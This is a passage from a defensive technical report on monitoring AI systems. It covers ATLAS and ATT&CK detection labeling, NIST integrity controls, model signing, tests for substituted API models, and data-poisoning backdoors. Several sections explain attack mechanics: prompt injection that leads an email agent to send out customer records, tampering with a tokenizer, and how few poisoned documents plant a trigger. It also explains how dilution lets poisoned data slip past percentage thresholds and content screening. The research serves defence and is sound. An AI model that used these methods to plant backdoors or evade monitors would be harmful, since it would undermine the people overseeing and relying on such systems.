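A rule author who starts with a technique can therefore find the relevant log for a particular operating system, and only has to write the condition. Some detection strategies also link events in sequence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATT&CK version 18 includes one for compromised suppliers that links tampering with a package or update, then its installation, then the program's first run.

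The coverage is nearly complete. Version 18 had 691 detection strategies for enterprise systems, the same as the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques. Version 20, dated October 13, 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for 706 techniques and sub-techniques.

ATLAS appears to have no equivalent. A technique's entry in the July 2026 data has a description, a maturity level, the kinds of system it applies to and sometimes a link to ATT&CK, but no field for detection or log sources. MITRE's ATLAS release notes give counts of tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but not of strategies or analytics.

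So the rule author has to supply the rest. Take Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the last step in the customer-list incident. Writing a rule for it means working out:

- *The event.* The agent calls its email tool with customer records in the message and an outside address as the recipient.
- *The log.* The application has to record each tool call with its arguments, and tag it with a session number that ties it to the user's request and the documents the agent read. Many applications don't, in which case a programmer has to change the application before anyone can write the rule.
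- *The condition.* For example, the recipient is outside the company's domain and the agent read an outside document earlier in the session.
- *The harmless explanations.* Marketing staff may ask the agent to send the same list to a mailing contractor every month.
- *The test.* Somebody has to stage the attack and check that the alert appears.

Of the 52 techniques in the April 2025 ATLAS matrix, Kressel and colleagues mark 12 as shared with ATT&CK, including phishing, the use of valid accounts and the exploitation of public-facing applications. Someone writing a detection for one of these can adapt an ATT&CK detection strategy. ATT&CK had none to adapt for poisoning, backdoors or evasion. CyberDefenders says most teams find that the two AI-specific tactics are blind spots, where nobody logs model queries or reviews prompts and tool calls.

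ATT&CK may itself fill part of the gap. Version 20 added techniques focused on AI, and Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists AI prompt injection among them. Since nearly every ATT&CK technique has a detection strategy, a rule author may soon find more practical help with prompt injection in ATT&CK than in the catalog made for AI.

### How Expel labels its alerts

Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems for attacks, puts ATLAS labels on its AI-related detections alongside the ATT&CK labels its analysts already used. *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (Crone, 2026) gives two rules for assigning the ATLAS labels. Each detection gets one primary technique, and the label describes observed behavior rather than suspected intent.

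Expel's rule about behavior is a sensible answer to the problem with goals. When the account in the earlier example sends 800 similar résumés to a screening model in an hour, an analyst following the rule could label the burst AI Model Inference API Access, which certainly happened. The ATLAS labels Exfiltration via ML Inference API, Evade ML Model and Cost Harvesting might also apply, but each depends on what the sender wants or whether the model was wrong. ATLAS is a catalog of steps, but some of its entries evidently describe goals, so analysts need a labeling rule to keep goals out of the alerts.

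Limiting each detection to one technique should stop a single alert from inflating the coverage figures. But Crone's worked example, an attack through hidden text in a document, gets two labels in sequence, prompt injection and tool misuse, and Crone doesn't say which is primary. Two labels seem more useful to the analyst in this case because they show how far the attack got.

Expel covers 13 of the 16 tactics. Crone calls the other three (reconnaissance, resource development and AI Attack Staging) "structural zeros" because the attacker does this work elsewhere, where no monitoring team could see it. That is true of much of this work, but not all of it. In a 2020 exercise described by CyberDefenders, Microsoft's red team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources, used the answers to build a working copy, and searched for inputs that the copy mishandled. The search needed only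 the copy, but the team's earlier queries and the inputs that finally fooled the model went to Microsoft's production system.

But all three tactics also include steps that can leave a trace on the defender's side. Reconnaissance includes Active Scanning, which probes the target's own systems. Under resource development, MITRE notes that a victim who hosts its own public models and data may learn who has fetched them. AI Attack Staging includes poisoning the target model, and MITRE says only that some techniques in that tactic can happen offline. For integrity monitoring, the empty staging column is the main concern because backdoors belong there.

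Expel sells the service that the figure describes. Crone counts tactics, a much coarser measure than techniques, and gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The labeling rules are useful regardless of how much weight the count of 13 deserves.

### SAFE-AI: from threats to controls

NIST's overlays connect attack classes to SP 800-53 controls. SAFE-AI makes a similar connection from ATLAS, and it came out in April 2025, nine months before NIST's annotated outline. Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements:

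- Environment: infrastructure, network, computing and storage.
- AI platform: the operating system, the application and the AI software.
- AI model: the program that turns inputs into outputs.
- AI data: the data for training and tuning.

For each threat, they describe the concern, list controls under the relevant elements, state the remaining risk and cite a related ATLAS technique. They select 100 controls across all threats. They also supply interview questions for assessors who check whether an organization has put the controls in place.

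The row on data poisoning cites AML.T0020. The concern is that an attacker tampers with an outside data set, or gets into the system and alters stored data, perhaps to plant a backdoor. Kressel and colleagues recommend checking and cleaning all data before use and testing the system continually. They assign these controls:

| System element | Controls |
|---|---|
| Environment | SC-07 (boundary protection), SC-08 (protection of data in transit) |
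| AI platform | None |
| AI model | SC-08 |
| AI data | AC-14 (actions allowed without logging in), CM-07 (least functionality), SC-08, SI-04 (system monitoring), SI-10 (input validation) |

Suppose the data set holds the sensor readings of NIST's maintenance model. Under SI-10, the company would reject readings in the wrong format or outside the sensor's physical range. Under SI-04, it would monitor the stored readings for signs of an attack, such as writes from an unfamiliar account. A poisoner who sent only plausible readings through a legitimate sensor would pass both checks.

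The stated residual risk comes from a different weakness. A company validates new data by comparing it with data it trusts, but the trusted data may be incomplete or unlike the data the system receives in operation. Kressel and colleagues warn that cleaning the data may not work in that case. They deserve credit for printing this warning next to the controls, because a reader who saw only the controls could easily think the problem was solved.

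Some rows have the same mismatch between text and labels that spoils NIST's entry for SI-04(02). For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues recommend baselines and continual testing, but the only control they list is SR-03, which deals with the supply chain. SI-07 is missing from the data poisoning row, although a hash would reveal any change to training data after its approval. It does appear in the row on backdoors and malware, under every element except the platform, and SI-04 appears there under all four. (A few rows also seem to have started as advice for one client: the residual risk for evasion mentions forms that bypass "an IRS gatekeeper".)

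SAFE-AI is most useful for attacks on which NIST has published least, such as indirect prompt injection, which has no worked entry in NIST's outline. SAFE-AI's row for this attack lists six controls, all for the AI platform: AC-06, AU-06, CM-05, SI-03, SI-04 and SI-10. An organization with a chatbot could have used this row since April 2025, bearing in mind the warning that injected text can come from any data source the organization doesn't control. The row covers monitoring the platform but doesn't specify which events to log.

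### Several chances to catch one attack

The best argument for organizing a monitor by the attacker's steps is that an attack usually has several, and the defender may only need to notice one. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) gives MITRE's general view that defenders should read their adversaries' playbooks, which are sequences of steps, and build the defense from them. If the rule for prompt injection misses an unfamiliar wording, the rule for outgoing mail can still fire, because the wording of the injection doesn't affect it.

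The advantage can be large even with poor rules. If an attack has k steps and a separate rule catches each with probability d, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one alert = 1 − (1 − d)^k.

With five steps and rules that each catch 30%, the chance is about 83%.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose the system handles a million harmless sessions a day and each rule fires on 0.01% of them. Five rules then raise about 500 false alerts a day. The team could alert an analyst only when two different rules fire in the same session. This lowers the chance of catching the attack to about 47%, but if the false alarms are also independent, a harmless session sets off two rules only about once in ten days. A team whose monitor is built around a single goal or class can't trade detections for fewer false alarms in this way.

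In practice the steps are not independent, so these figures overstate how well the method works. If the application doesn't log tool calls, every rule that relies on those logs fails at once. Harmless events also occur together. For example, an employee who asks an agent to read a supplier's contract and mail back comments will trigger both the rule for outside documents and the rule for outside mail.

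There is also a practical argument. Security teams already think in terms of ATT&CK's tactics, and many attacks on AI begin as ordinary intrusions. An attacker may steal a password by phishing, then move through the network to the training pipeline before reaching the model. ATLAS lets a team follow the whole attack in one scheme with the same tools. Crone says that an analyst who has never seen a particular pattern can look up its technique, read about related techniques under the same tactic and have a plan within a minute. The one-minute figure comes from a vendor, but the process is believable because knowing the current step narrows down what probably came before it and what may come next. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) found that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

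### What a colored cell is worth

A shared vocabulary can also produce checkbox exercises. MITRE publishes ATLAS Navigator, a web app for annotating the matrix, and an obvious use for it is to color in green every technique that has a rule. The chart doesn't show how well those rules work, but a manager who sees mostly green may well conclude that the monitor catches most attacks.

One narrow rule is enough to color a cell, and sometimes several. LLM Prompt Injection was listed under four tactics in April 2025, so a rule matching a single phrase would have colored cells in four of the 14 columns.

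Coverage percentages can change even when a team's defenses stay the same. Suppose a team had rules for 50 ATLAS techniques in September 2025 and never changed them. Its coverage would have fallen from 76% to 60% in November and about 50% the following May, because MITRE kept adding techniques. The team would be no worse at catching the attacks it had caught before. Another team could raise its percentage by writing 20 weak rules in an afternoon. Comparing vendors by coverage, or paying them for it, therefore encourages weak rules.

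An empty cell is much better evidence that detection is missing than a colored cell is that detection works. If a team has no rule for poisoned training data, it almost certainly won't get an alert labeled with that technique, and people who would never read the rules can see this gap on the chart. To learn how well the rules behind the colored cells work, the team has to measure their true-positive and false-positive rates, which requires attacks to test against.

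MITRE has started to work on this. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. Users can swap in different models, and MITRE plans to connect the playbooks to Caldera, its tool for running simulated attacks. A team could run such a playbook every month and replace a green cell with a detection rate, such as 14 of 20 staged injections caught. This would still test only attacks somebody had already thought of, but it would reveal rules that match only one phrase.

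MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also has a research project on ambiguous techniques, which intruders and honest employees carry out in much the same way. According to its summary, the project's latest phase is meant to provide minimum telemetry requirements and a method of scoring confidence. Another of the Center's projects, Attack Flow, now in version 4, helps defenders turn evidence from an incident into connected flows, according to the Center's *Blog Posts*. This suits attacks where no single step looks suspicious.

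This is a good reply to the objection, at least for ATT&CK, whose techniques already have named log sources. For ATLAS, somebody would first have to decide on the minimum telemetry for a prompt injection or a poisoned data set. Many of the steps in an attack on an agent are also highly ambiguous, because the company bought the agent to read documents, search databases and send emails. To tell the theft of a customer list from the agent's normal work, an analyst needs to know what this agent normally reads, searches and sends.

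## The case for watching the system's own state

A monitor can start from knowledge of normal behavior instead of a list of attacks. The security team records the system's expected files and settings, its usual answers and its permitted actions, and the monitor raises an alert when anything differs from that record. It raises the same alert whether the cause is an injected instruction, a backdoor or an ordinary bug.

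### Who argues for it

The argument comes mostly from engineers who build tools for verifying software. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a "claimant model", in which a model's producer signs claims about it, such as its hash or the inputs to its training, and each user decides whose claims to trust. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the launch announcement of an open-source signing tool, recommends that every machine-learning pipeline include signing. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) base their approach on reproducible builds, a practice in which outsiders rebuild a program from its source and check that they get the same bytes. Users can then verify the program instead of trusting its publisher.

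The most radical version is SP 800-53's own control SI-14, non-persistence, under which an organization regularly replaces components with fresh copies from a trusted source. NIST points out that the organization doesn't first have to determine whether a component has been compromised, which is often difficult. If a server reloads its model from read-only storage every night, any tampering with the running copy lasts a day at most, even if nobody notices it.

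SAFE-AI is organized around ATLAS, but it also supports part of the argument. Kressel and colleagues concede that not every adversarial action is knowable, and add that accidents can have similar consequences. A monitor that compares a file with its baseline detects an unknown attack and an accident equally well, because both change the file. These writers' methods work without attack classes, though none of them proposes abandoning the classes.

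### SI-7 and its enhancements

Control SI-7 fits this view best. The organization chooses what to check and how to respond. The table lists the enhancements that matter most for AI and the classes of cloud service whose FedRAMP baselines include them. Class D has the most requirements. The last column is an illustration, since NIST wrote the controls for software in general.

| Control | Requirement | FedRAMP classes | Possible use for an AI system |
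|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7(1) | Check integrity at startup, at chosen events or on a schedule | C, D | Hash the model's files each time a server loads them |
| SI-7(5) | Shut down, restart or apply chosen safeguards automatically | D | Refuse to load a model whose hashes differ |
| SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect changes | None | Sign the list of hashes |
| SI-7(7) | Make detected changes part of incident response | C, D | Open a case when a system prompt changes without approval |
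| SI-7(12) | Verify user-installed software before it runs | None | Check a model that an employee downloaded |
| SI-7(15) | Authenticate software before installation | D | Accept only models that an approved supplier has signed |

SI-7(6) is the control closest to model signing, and no FedRAMP class requires it. A Class C service could therefore rely on plain hashes. An intruder who gains access to both the model and the stored hash can replace both, and the comparison will still succeed. A signature prevents this as long as the signing key is stored elsewhere.

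NIST's examples of automatic responses for SI-7(5) are reversing the change, halting the system and triggering an audit alert. Organizations can choose a different response for each type of information. Reversing the change makes sense for a model file with a trusted copy in storage. Halting the system turns every false alarm into an outage, so it is best kept for checks that almost never raise false alarms.

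### What can be fixed and checked

An AI system has more parts to check than the model file. In its draft overlay, NIST extends the ordinary control on baseline configurations, CM-02, to the AI software stack, data and pipeline configurations, and the files that configure the model. For a chatbot or agent, a reasonable list would be:

| Component | What to record | Why it changes legitimately |
|---|---|---|
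| Weights (the model's parameters) | Hash of each file | Retraining, fine-tuning, compression |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces a model reads | Hash of each file | New model version |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | Hash and approved text | Edits by the product team |
| Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does | Hash of each description | Updates by the tool's supplier |
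| Retrieval index, the store of documents the model can search | Each document's hash, source and date | New documents, perhaps every hour |
| Training-data manifest, a list of the files used in training | Hash and source of each file | New batches of data |

The weights are the easiest to check because they change least often. A retrieval index changes all the time, and a hash shows only that a document is the same as when it arrived. If an attacker planted an instruction in the document before then, the hash will still match.

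Checking only a model's weights misses attacks on the other files in its release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata around a model, which people often modify after somebody has signed the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents this attack by construction, but open model hubs rarely do this because their users treat templates as code to edit freely.

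### Model signing, step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format in which one signature covers the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and data sets together. The process has four steps:

1. *Hash.* The producer's software calculates a hash for each file. For extremely large models, it can hash portions of a file separately.
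2. *List.* It writes every file's path and hash into a manifest in a standard form.
3. *Sign.* It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the producer holds.
4. *Verify.* The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this immediately before loading the model into memory.

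Producers who don't want to manage a private key can use Sigstore, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore ties the certificate to the identity of a developer or an automated workflow and records each signing event in a public log that nobody can edit, so a company can discover that a rogue insider has signed a model in its name.

The example in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) uses bert-base-uncased, a small language model. With a key pair, the producer runs the first of these commands and the user runs the second:

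```text
model_signing sign key bert-base-uncased --signature model.sig --private_key key.priv
model_signing verify key bert-base-uncased --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

Suppose an intruder then gets into the storage server and edits the tokenizer file, so that "good" has the number that belonged to "bad" and the reverse. A program that uses the model to sort product reviews would now misread many of them. With invented, shortened hashes, the verifier would find:

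| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash at loading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7b1e… | 7b1e… | Match |
| tokenizer.json | d241… | c94a… | Mismatch |
| model.safetensors (weights) | 68d4… | 68d4… | Match |

Verification fails even though the weights are untouched. If the intruder writes the new hash into the manifest, the manifest no longer matches its signature. If the intruder signs the altered manifest with another key, the new signature fails to verify against the user's copy of the producer's public key. The same check detects corrupted downloads and tampering by a dishonest website that redistributes models, without a specific rule for any of these cases.

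### What passes the check

Signing shares the limits of any file comparison: a backdoor trained in before signing passes, and so does an injected prompt that changes no file. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication. (Scanning a finished model for backdoors is a separate technique.)

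Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose going further back, with a gate that checks signed claims about a model's data, code and security scans before admitting it to a trusted environment. A company could then reject a model trained on unapproved data, but it would still admit one trained on an approved data set that somebody had secretly poisoned. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that current methods cannot efficiently tie signed statements about training data to the resulting model.

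Even changes to files can go undetected, depending on how the check is done. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes verification for KServe, a widely used platform for running models, and identifies several weaknesses. An attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older model with a valid signature, perhaps one with a known flaw, so the policy should specify the model's name and version as well as the signer. Someone with access to the running system can also change the files after the check. And if the platform restarts only the main program, it reuses the stored files without verifying them again.

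Kliukovkin's proposed "enforce" mode is a practical form of SI-7(5). The model doesn't start if verification fails for any reason. A missing signature counts as a failure, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin accepts that this lets anyone who can damage the stored files stop the service from starting. A "warn" mode starts the model anyway and reports the failure. Kliukovkin intends it only for migration and says that it provides no integrity guarantee.

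Hashing the file adds little time if the software does it during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests on a 140 GB file, roughly the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, this added less than 0.1%. Hashing the file in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, taking the total from 37 minutes to 57.

A harder problem is that many people run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, someone, usually a third party, quantizes it by storing each weight in fewer bits. This changes all the hashes, so the developer's signature can't be used to verify the result. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment that produced it.

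The gap looks fixable. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied up to two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. Without an exact match, a verifier has to tolerate some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, harmless variation could conceal random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and the statistical test missed a targeted edit. Exact reproduction is therefore worth the trouble, though it would also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

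### Comparing a model's answers with a reference

A customer who uses a model through a supplier's API (an interface for sending requests over the internet) cannot hash the model file, but can send fixed test prompts and compare the answers with a reference. Because language models pick words partly at random, two unmodified copies often answer differently, so the comparison has to be statistical.

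*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao and colleagues (2024), set the pattern. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the method takes samples from a trusted model and from the API and tests whether both come from the same distribution. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

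Gao and colleagues score similarity by comparing two texts position by position. For one-word answers, the score can be 1 if the words match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the API's answers are split evenly. The average similarity is 0.68 between two reference answers, 0.5 between two API answers, and 0.5 between one of each, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical. The tester raises an alert when the value is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

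*Forty Questions* (2026) reports a simpler test that uses one-word answers to identify the model behind an endpoint, the address at which a supplier offers a model. Its reference data come from a census that put 96 questions, such as "Name a color", to 105 models, eight times each. Most models give the same answers to most questions, but each has its own habits. One may repeatedly answer "petrichor" where the others answer "lavender". The method counts how often each model gave each answer in the census, then works out which model makes the endpoint's answers most likely. If model A answered "petrichor" in six of eight trials and model B in one, that answer favors A by six to one. The method multiplies the ratios from separate questions.

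Of 96 endpoints tested, 92 matched the model they were supposed to serve. Of the four exceptions, one was a confirmed substitution, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unresolved. The test is evidently good at telling models apart, but it wasn't enough by itself to settle the last three cases.

A team that wants to run such a test regularly can follow the protocol in *One Token Is Enough* (2026):

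1. Collect reference answers from a trusted deployment of the model.
2. Pick some of the test questions and put each to the endpoint several times.
3. For each question, measure how far the endpoint's distribution of answers is from the reference.
4. Average these distances, and accept the endpoint if the average is at or below a threshold.

Lowering the detection threshold catches more substituted models but also causes more false alarms. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models, across four benchmarks and eight model configurations, at a significance level of 0.05. An honest supplier fails about one test in 20 at that level, so a customer who ran one test every hour would get roughly one false alarm a day. The test flagged GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at one reseller on two of the benchmarks. A pass means only that the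 samples revealed no difference, and the paper warns against treating it as proof that the reseller supplied the advertised model.

Suppliers can also cheat selectively, by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect this. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and many from a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The method needs only one API answer per prompt and works with natural prompts, which makes the audit harder for a supplier to recognize.

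A system's state can also vary when its supplier is honest, which can cause false alarms. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that an endpoint's serving configuration drifted and rotated through many distinct states while its supplier considered the model unchanged. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its threshold across a range of legitimate configurations. This should reduce false alarms, but accepting a wider range of behavior also leaves more room for small, harmful changes.

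These tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, because one of their few fixed questions would have to contain the attacker's trigger. They also check only the model's answers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method for checking hosted models, explicitly does not verify tool execution or an agent's interaction with its environment.

### Lists of permitted actions

For an agent, the most useful baseline may be a list of what it is allowed to do. Under SI-10(5), NIST applies the idea of permitted software to inputs, by restricting them to trusted sources and approved formats. The draft overlay extends least privilege to AI agents, which should have only the access their work requires. Writing the same restrictions as conditions on tool calls gives a monitor something definite to check. For the company's email agent, the list might be:

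| Tool | Permitted use | Response to anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Files in the user's own folders, attachments to the user's email | Log it and alert |
| Customer database | One customer record per request | Block and alert |
| Email | Recipients inside the company, plus three named contractors | Hold for the user's approval |

Indirect prompt injection is much easier to handle this way than by checking files, because the email to a stranger is outside the list. The monitor doesn't have to recognize the injection or even have a record of the document that contained it.

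The list of permitted actions fails when an attack requires only those actions. If an injected instruction tells the agent to give a false summary of a contract, the agent only has to read a document and answer the user, both of which are permitted. An attacker who has taken over a contractor's mailbox could have the agent send data there without triggering an alert. Tightening the list helps, but an agent that needs approval for every email is much less useful.

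A team can also learn the baseline from past activity, as SI-4(13) suggests, which saves the work of writing a list. A learned profile adapts to unusual jobs that nobody thought to list. But if an attack is under way while the team collects the data, the profile will treat the attack as normal. A written list is therefore safer for actions that can do serious damage.

### Legitimate changes break the baseline

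The main drawback of this approach is that healthy systems change constantly. In a hypothetical system, staff change each of 50 baselined components every two weeks, which produces 1,300 departures from baseline a year. If the monitor raises an alert for each departure and only one is an attack, its precision is below 0.1%.

Signatures remove most of these alerts. When an approved pipeline signs every new version, the monitor can ignore correctly signed changes. This takes organization because each contributor needs to attest to its own part, and some production models have dozens of contributors, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. The monitor then checks whether a change was authorized, but an authorized update can still be harmful. If poisoned hiring results reached the résumé screener through its normal retraining, the pipeline would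 sign the damaged model.

Behavioral baselines have no such shortcut. After each model update, the team has to collect new reference answers and decide that the new model is sound before treating those answers as correct. Statistical drift tests help show how much has changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

### Naming the attack afterwards

The other drawback is that an alert doesn't show what caused it. A failed hash comparison could mean a damaged disk, a colleague who forgot to sign a release, or an intruder. An attack class would at least give the analyst a first guess.

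Supporters of the approach can reply that responders can act before they classify the attack. Loading the signed copy of a changed file is a good first step whether the cause was an intruder or a faulty disk, and holding an agent's message to a stranger is right whether the cause was an attack or a fault. The analyst can assign a NIST or ATLAS label during the investigation, with far more evidence than was available when the detection rule fired. SP 800-53 already provides for this. SI-7(7) makes detected changes part of incident response, and SI-2(7), which NIST added in August 2025, requires root cause analysis of failures. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7* also maps SI-7 to ATT&CK techniques, which gives the analyst a list of possibilities to start from.

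This reply is persuasive for files, because the storage server's log will usually show which account made the change, but it is weaker for behavior. The two unresolved endpoints in *Forty Questions* show that a tester who sees only answers may never learn the cause. The cause can also determine whether the first response worked. If the agent mailed the list because of a backdoor in its signed model, reloading that model restores the backdoor. If an injected document was responsible, it may still be in the index, where other agents can read it. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs a record of what the agent read before it acted, which the team must have started keeping before the alert.

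## Backdoors: can a hidden behavior be monitored

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger, so all three kinds of monitor have difficulty detecting it. A monitor built around goals has no harm to detect until the trigger is used. A monitor built around the attacker's steps has to detect when the backdoor is planted, which may have happened months earlier at another company. A monitor built around a known-good state compares the model with a baseline that may already contain the backdoor. How much any of them can detect depends partly on how the backdoor got in.

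### How a backdoor gets in

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is through training data. The attacker writes examples that pair the trigger with the desired behavior, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies public comment sections as a practical place to plant such text, because web scrapers may collect the comments along with the page. Earlier research targeted Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training corpus. An attacker who posts comments never touches the developer's systems, so there is no intrusion to log. The only traces are the poisoned records and any note the developer kept of their source.

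Someone with access to the training machines or the parameter file can instead change the weights directly. A storage log may record the write, and checking the model's signature reveals the change if it was made after signing.

A malicious supplier can use either method, and the customer's logs will record only an ordinary download with a valid signature. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this threat from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which runs when somebody loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, but they don't help with a behavior the model has learned.

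### Rules at four points

A security team could write rules for backdoors at four points in a model's life:

| Point | Candidate rule | Log needed | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | A record has no approved source, or its source changed recently | Source, date and hash of each record | New suppliers, websites that moved |
| Data intake | One rare string appears in many otherwise unrelated records | Searchable copy of the text | Product codes, legal boilerplate, error messages |
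| Training | The code, data list or settings differ from the approved job, or the weights change unexpectedly | Job settings, saved copies of the model | Restarted jobs, new data, a changed learning rate |
| Model acceptance | Adding some string to ordinary prompts sharply changes the output | Model files, scanner's candidates and scores | Strings that would jailbreak any model |
| Use | A rare input pattern repeatedly comes with an unusual output | Full inputs and outputs, grouped by session | Specialist jargon, genuine qualifications |

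Most of these alerts would fall under .023 (backdoor poisoning) in NIST's index, although they come from different logs and belong to different teams.

### Why the percentage of bad records misleads

Two studies suggest, for different reasons, that it is a poor rule to accept a data set whenever the estimated percentage of bad records is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the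 model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the units of text a model processes).

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. A threshold of 0.1% of training tokens would admit about 155,000 such documents, more than 600 times what the attacker needs. Random inspection wouldn't help much either, because if ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250.

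Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. But 250 is not a universal constant, because gibberish is a simple behavior to teach and they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives realistic safety training afterwards. The number of poisoned examples also doesn't always determine how well an attack works. In the attack described in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000.

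Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger, so even a low percentage of poisoned data may not be reassuring. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

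Next, they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly credits the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their regression model expresses this as

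L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)),

where L is the fraction of the hidden behavior that appears with the trigger, P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behavior with the task and with the trigger. With the values used for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Clean data on an unrelated task (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

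The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers to an image classifier, where adding correctly labeled digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits the attacker had never poisoned. The language models were small, though, and Clarke and colleagues haven't tested the effect in pretraining.

In the German experiment, the backdoor went from useless to effective as the poisoned share fell from 100% to under 5%. This is worse for a percentage-based rule than the 250-document result. A team that diluted a suspicious batch could activate the attack. A team that tested the batch by itself would pass it, as would a filter that checked every record for harmful content. In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

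Better intake rules would use provenance and absolute counts. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a search for near-duplicate documents would probably find nothing, because the ordinary text and the gibberish differed each time. A search for a rare string shared by 250 unrelated documents could find the trigger, but it would also return many harmless strings, such as product codes. Fine-tuning data sets are smaller, so a team can also record which person or model wrote each example. It can test new data inside the full mixture, using prompts that contain whatever distinguishes the new batch, such as a user's name, or it can remove these features. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

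### Watching the training run

Rules on the training job take little effort and can detect a colleague or intruder who swaps the code or the data list. They miss poisoned examples in the approved data, because the job still runs as planned.

The alternative is to watch how the weights change. *BackFlush* (2026) describes POTS, which periodically fine-tunes saved copies of the model on clean data and checks for unusual drift in the weights between them. According to *BackFlush*, POTS treats poisoning early in training as normal and misses backdoors that an attacker adds after the initial training. An attacker can also spread the poison over many updates, so that each change resembles ordinary drift. Weight changes are therefore better used to trigger a scan of the model than to alert an analyst.

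### Scanning a finished model

A scanner can look for the trigger without knowing how it got in. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

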